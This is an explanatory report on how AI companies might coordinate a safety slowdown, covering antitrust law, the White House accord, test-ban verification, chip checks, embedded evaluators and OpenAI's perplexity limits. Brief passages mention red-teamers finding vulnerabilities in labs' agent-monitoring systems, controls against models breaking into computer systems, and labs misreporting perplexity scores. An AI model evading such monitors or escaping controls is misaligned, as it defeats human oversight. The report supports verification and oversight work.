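The Supreme Court has also rejected the argument that competition is unsafe. An American engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, claiming that low bids would produce shoddy and dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the court held that competitors could not justify restricting competition by arguing that it was bad for the public. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous.

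The companies' better defence is that they never made an agreement. Four executives endorsed an essay, but endorsing a policy is not the same as promising a rival to carry it out. The companies' continued releases make the September declarations look empty to campaigners, but may help the companies in court because they support this defence. Proof of a real joint slowdown would help the plaintiffs.

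The law thus allows each company to slow down alone, which is what it is least willing to do, but creates legal risk for companies that share the burden by slowing down together. A conditional pledge falls between these two cases because each company may decide for itself to stop, but a court could treat several companies' promises that take effect together as an agreement.

Amodei and Altman disagreed about how much this mattered. Amodei wrote in September that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving others confidence in its safety. Each was right about part of the plan, since a company can admit evaluators on its own but needs its competitors' agreement to set a common rate of progress.

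The government has at least three ways to help:

- **Guidance.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The Federal Trade Commission can issue a similar opinion. Guidance is quick to change, but such a letter does not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.
- **An exemption.** Congress could permit specified safety agreements and bar private suits over them. The risk is that companies would then use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.
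- **A statute that sets the limit itself.** If a law required every company to wait 90 days, none would need to negotiate with its rivals. A regulator could also enforce it against a company that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. The Chamber did not name them or say how many answered. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, while another doubted that Congress could write a single exemption that worked well. One respondent thought the best policy was regulation in advance, rather than guidance or an exemption. Amodei was proposing something similar by the end of November.

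Companies could obey a government cap on AI capability without making any agreement with each other, so his move from industry coordination in September to legislation in November avoids much of the antitrust problem. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not, because they left open who would set the limits, and companies that agreed on a cap among themselves would be limiting the quality of what they sell.

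The lawsuit was still going in mid-November. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case. The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement or whether a safety slowdown can be lawful.

### What was in force on 3 December

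By early December several measures were under way, but none of them required the leading companies to slow down together.

| Measure | Status | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal antitrust law | Binding | May forbid companies to agree on a slower pace |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Voluntary | Slows Anthropic only, for as long as it chooses |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | No direct limit |
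| White House accord | Voluntary, with target dates | No direct limit |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Announced by both governments | No limit |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed | Would impose a 60- to 90-day wait and capability thresholds |
| Altman and Brockman's two principles | Proposed | Would set a ceiling, with no figure yet |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposed | Would ban superintelligence |

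The accord had the nearest deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December to set them. By 31 December each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It was also to announce how it would introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027. By then each company would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review whether it was complying with the accord.

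## Checking whether others keep their safety promises

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, so its rivals still have to decide how far to trust the audit. The American, British and Soviet governments had a similar problem between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to ban nuclear tests. They agreed on much of a treaty, but not on how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

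### Earthquakes and explosions

A nuclear test in the open air is hard to hide, because radioactive debris drifts across borders and aircraft can collect it. A test deep underground may leave no sign abroad except a tremor, which could be mistaken for one of the Soviet Union's many earthquakes. The best clue for telling them apart was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on every side, while an earthquake usually pushes it outwards in some directions and pulls it inwards in others. Distant instruments can record this difference if the tremor is strong, but background noise hides it if the tremor is weak.

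In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 monitoring posts. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the posts could not identify. Political talks began that October, but within months the Americans produced new data from their own underground tests, which suggested that the network would confuse many more earthquakes with explosions than the scientists had thought. The Soviet delegation saw this as an excuse to demand more inspections.

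Albert Latter, an American physicist, then calculated that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which could in theory weaken the tremor by a factor of about 300. Edward Teller, who wanted the United States to keep testing, stressed this danger. His motives are a fair reason for suspicion, but the physics was largely right. In 1966 an American test in a cavity produced a tremor about 70 times weaker than normal, so sincere supporters of a ban also had reason to worry.

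The Americans and British at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said that number would be enough, but Dean denied it. The Americans came down to seven and stopped there, partly because Kennedy doubted the Senate would accept fewer. Khrushchev felt they had tricked him.

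A made-up example shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose instruments fail to identify 100 tremors in a year, and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site. Three inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, seven a 53 per cent chance and 20 a 90 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. Even a 27 per cent risk of exposure might have deterred a government with little to gain from a few small tests, so the difference between three and seven inspections was probably not worth losing a treaty over.

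Khrushchev said that inspections were a cover for spying. He had reason to want secrecy, which for several years had hidden how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Both governments could therefore want a ban and still reject the number of inspections the other proposed.

In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on a complete ban. Their treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could check the others with its own instruments. It did not ban underground tests unless radioactive debris crossed a border, and it required no inspections. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued, and countries carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

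### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the problem in the test-ban talks is the main obstacle to arms control in general. An inspector has to see enough to be confident that a country is complying, but what the inspector sees may also help an enemy attack that country. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no such level exists.

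They found this trade-off among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Together these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

The Iraqi case shows how the trade-off can make an actor look guilty. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Its government feared that the inspectors' findings would reach countries that wanted to overthrow it, and in 1999 newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had the weapons, but the United States found no stockpiles after it invaded in 2003.

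AI companies face the same trade-off. An assessor who reads a company's training code can judge its safety work, but also learns methods that competitors would pay for. An assessor who studies how the company guards its model weights learns what a thief would need to know. A company's refusal to be inspected is therefore some evidence that it is hiding poor safety work, but not very strong evidence, because careful companies also have secrets to protect.

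### What an alarm proves

Even a good inspection leaves doubt. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and that an inspection detects 80 per cent of cheats but also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest parties.

If 100 of 1,000 such rivals cheat, the inspection raises an alarm for 80 of the cheats and 45 of the 900 honest parties. So 80 of the 125 alarms are correct, and a rival that triggers an alarm has a 64 per cent chance of being a cheat, up from 10 per cent before the inspection. The other 875 rivals get a clean result, but 20 of them are cheats, so a rival with a clean result still has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being one.

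The table shows how much these answers depend on what the inspecting side believed beforehand.

| Chance of cheating before the inspection | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |

When cheating is rare, most alarms are false. If 1 per cent of parties are cheating, six in seven alarms are false. If inspectors check an honest party every month, and each check is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. An agreement that ends at the first alarm will therefore probably not last long, even if everyone complies.

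High stakes make a clean inspection less reassuring. Suppose a company gains 1 unit if both sides keep an agreement, and loses 50 if its rival secretly cheats. It should stay in the agreement only if the chance of cheating is below about 2 per cent. After a clean inspection the chance is still 2.3 per cent, so the company should leave even though its rival is almost certainly honest.

A second clean result would lower the chance to about 0.5 per cent if the two inspections were independent. They may not be, since a trick that works on one inspection will probably work on the next. Two different methods, such as an inspection and a confidential interview with staff, would give better protection than the same method twice.

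### Signals that only a sincere actor would send

An actor can also prove its intentions through its conduct. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). An actor's words prove little, because an untrustworthy actor can say the same thing. A costly signal is an act that a trustworthy actor would be willing to perform but an untrustworthy one would avoid because it would lose too much by it.

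Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In a 1987 treaty, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, and accepted the intrusive inspections that Khrushchev had resisted. The next year he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops, and asked for nothing in return. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops, so Western leaders had good reason to change their minds about him.

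The same reasoning applies to a lab that delays its next model to persuade a rival to slow down. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two kinds of lab might do this:

- A sincere lab cares only whether AI turns out well. Each month of delay costs it 1 unit, and it gains 6 if its rival then slows down.
- An ambitious lab wants to win. Each month costs it 3 units, because it is giving up the lead it values. It gains 9 if its rival slows down.

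The ambitious lab will delay for up to three months and the sincere lab for up to six, so only a delay of more than three months shows that a lab is sincere.

But distrust can stop a sincere lab from sending the signal. If it thinks its rival is careless, it will consider each month of delay dangerous. Suppose this raises the loss it expects from delay to 2.5 units a month. It will then delay for no more than 2.4 months, which an ambitious lab would also accept. The sincere lab therefore cannot prove its sincerity by delaying, and its rival will reasonably go on suspecting it.

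A costly signal also works only if the other side can see it. OpenAI apparently did not know in 2022 that Anthropic was holding back its chatbot. Even a visible signal of good intentions does not show that a lab is competent.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

Some parts of AI development are much easier to observe than others.

| What outsiders want to know | How hard it is to observe |
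|---|---|
| Who has advanced chips | Fairly easy in bulk, because few companies make them, though smugglers can move small numbers |
| How much power a data centre uses | Fairly easy, because large sites need grid connections and cooling equipment that satellites can see |
| Whether a large training run is under way | Possible but uncertain, because it uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, but so can other work |
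| How fast algorithms are improving | Hard, because an improvement may be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head |
| How a company uses its models internally | Hard, because research agents run on the same chips as ordinary work |
| How good its safety work is | Hard, because it takes expert judgement as well as access |

Physical evidence can raise false alarms. A power reading may show that a data centre is busy, but the chips could be training a new model or answering customers' questions. Physical evidence also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a developer can match today's model with a ninth of the computing power. A limit on computing power would then have to keep falling, and a secret project would become easier to hide.

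A company could also keep a promise not to start a large training run while using its existing models to make rapid progress on designing their successor. Rivals would see idle construction sites and unchanged electricity use. Like an underground nuclear test, this work would be hard to detect, and it involves recursive self-improvement, the activity that Amodei most wants to slow.

### Checking an agreement between states

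Proposals for verifying an agreement between states concentrate on chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks that could eventually work largely independently of one another. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that evaded one layer might still be caught by another.

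In 2025, members of MIRI's staff drafted a treaty that would limit the computing power used in a training run. Countries would track their AI chips and let inspectors check what the chips were doing. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Countries record sales and count the chips in known data centres | Could begin soon, but would miss chips that nobody declared |
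| Checking location | A trusted server measures how quickly a chip answers it | Close to ready |
| Inspecting data centres | Inspectors visit declared sites and compare the equipment with the records | Inspectors know how to do this, but states would have to let them in |
| Recording and repeating work | Devices record a sample of what chips do, and inspectors repeat it | Needs more development and testing by people trying to cheat |
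| Rules built into chips | A secure processor blocks work that breaks an agreed rule | Needs new hardware, and then years to replace older chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations, with protection from punishment | Could begin soon, but is weakest where governments can punish staff |

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender. The Chip Security bill, which Mowshowitz lists among the three that Amodei wants passed, grew out of a 2025 proposal to require such checks on exported chips. The check can show that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but not what the chip is computing.

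Recording work and repeating parts of it is a better answer to the conflict between openness and secrecy. The developer first hands over a digital fingerprint of its records, so it cannot alter them later without being caught. Inspectors then choose parts of the work at random and repeat them in a secure facility that neither side can take data out of. If the results do not match, the records are false. If 1 per cent of the recorded pieces are false, repeating 300 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the method cannot find chips that the developer never declared, so it depends on good tracking of chips.

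Chips with built-in rules would need less inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that reveals tampering. The processor would check whether the chip's work complied with agreed rules. A state would have to trust that the processor had no hidden way to spy on it or switch off its chips. American and Chinese engineers would both want to examine the design, and each government might fear what the other's engineers learned from it.

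No AI treaty exists, so none of these methods has been tested against a government determined to cheat on one. Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Governments could start with tracking and inspections while engineers worked on the rest, but they would have to accept more doubt about compliance in an early agreement than in a later one.

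### Evaluators inside the company

Companies can let others inspect much more than chips. Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

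Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes banking as the precedent for Anthropic's plan to host independent evaluators. Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators place examiners inside banks to notice dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

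The main difference between bank examiners and AI evaluators is power. Bank examiners work for the government. A bank cannot choose or dismiss them, and their agencies can order it to change. An AI company invites its evaluators, who can publish criticism but cannot order changes. Even official power does not guarantee success. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had found many of its weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

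Anthropic and OpenAI then had to negotiate what evaluators could say. In September, Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

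The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. But staff may be less frank with evaluators if a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one lab can't compare its standards with those of its rivals.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

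Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what they cover. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it.

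Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity group SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting with a small role is a sensible way to build trust, but it gives an evaluator that wants more access a reason to avoid offending the company.

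Critics think the access falls short of the promise. Mowshowitz writes that the labs are not providing full employee-like access because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that the banking comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

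Krell is right that such a small team will miss things, but outsiders have found real problems with fewer people. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These investigations show that access helps, although they can't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

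METR's earlier work also shows why it wanted more access. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, Anthropic provided a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Much of the evidence was not public. This arrangement is good if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could mislead reviewers by choosing what to send them. That would be harder if the reviewers could search the company's systems and talk to its staff.

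Evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, which makes it less likely to need any one company's goodwill to survive, but it still needs a company's goodwill for access. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would remove that dependence if it let a public body choose the evaluators.

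The evaluator can also be a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Still, an organisation with access to several frontier labs would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, so the companies' caution is at least partly justified. METR keeps its embedded team's work secret even from its other researchers who work with Anthropic.

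How useful this is to a rival depends on what METR reports. Nobody outside Anthropic could see whether it postponed its November training run. An embedded team could check the original schedule, confirm that the run had not begun and see how much other research continued. If METR published those findings, the delay would be a much better signal to rivals. Anthropic says METR can publish its conclusions about the company's practices, so this seems possible unless the redactions cover training schedules.

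### Measuring AI by how well it predicts text

OpenAI has proposed a way to compare the models themselves. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which suggests that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A developer would not exceed a limit until people got better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Language models learn in pretraining by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about text it did not see in training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The table shows perplexity itself, calculated from OpenAI's figures on the assumption that they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

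| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | Abilities OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities have emerged as perplexity has fallen, and that nobody could predict which ones. He expects AI to help discover better pretraining methods, perhaps in a sudden burst as early as 2027. Companies could use perplexity to track the resulting progress, whether people or machines made the discoveries. This is an advantage over a limit on computing power, which a better algorithm can get around.

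OpenAI acknowledges four limitations. Companies use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason at length before answering. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is impossible to predict. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

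The third limitation has already mattered. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have shown almost no progress during those years. He still considers perplexity a useful measure, and thanks OpenAI for publishing the figures despite the real disadvantage to itself.

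Companies can compare their models, at least when they test them on the same data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that one of his company's models scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese edition of Head Topics (2026). But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he also warns that different labs' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which it is unlikely to share with every competitor. A shared test would need new data that no company had trained on, and someone trustworthy to keep that data secret.

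Companies now want low perplexity, but a binding limit would also give them a reason to report a higher score, because a low one could stop them from continuing. They could do this by submitting an older version of the model. They could also move their effort into methods that the score does not measure. An embedded evaluator would therefore need to confirm which model was tested and what the company did with it afterwards.

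Publishing the scores could even make a race worse by showing hostile rivals how close they are, which is the information hazard described in the race models. That risk is more worth taking if the companies use the scores to agree on limits.

According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify what improvement in monitoring would allow companies to pass the first limit, or who would verify the improvement. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman added that the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say who would check that labs obeyed the limits or what would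 happen if a lab broke them.

Perplexity also wouldn't settle OpenAI's complaint that it cannot tell whether other labs work to comparable standards. The score shows how far a competitor has advanced, but two labs with the same score could differ greatly in how well they monitor their agents or protect their weights. To compare these safeguards, OpenAI would need evaluators inside Google, Anthropic and the other labs who applied the same tests and could publish the results. It would also have to give those evaluators the same access to its own work.
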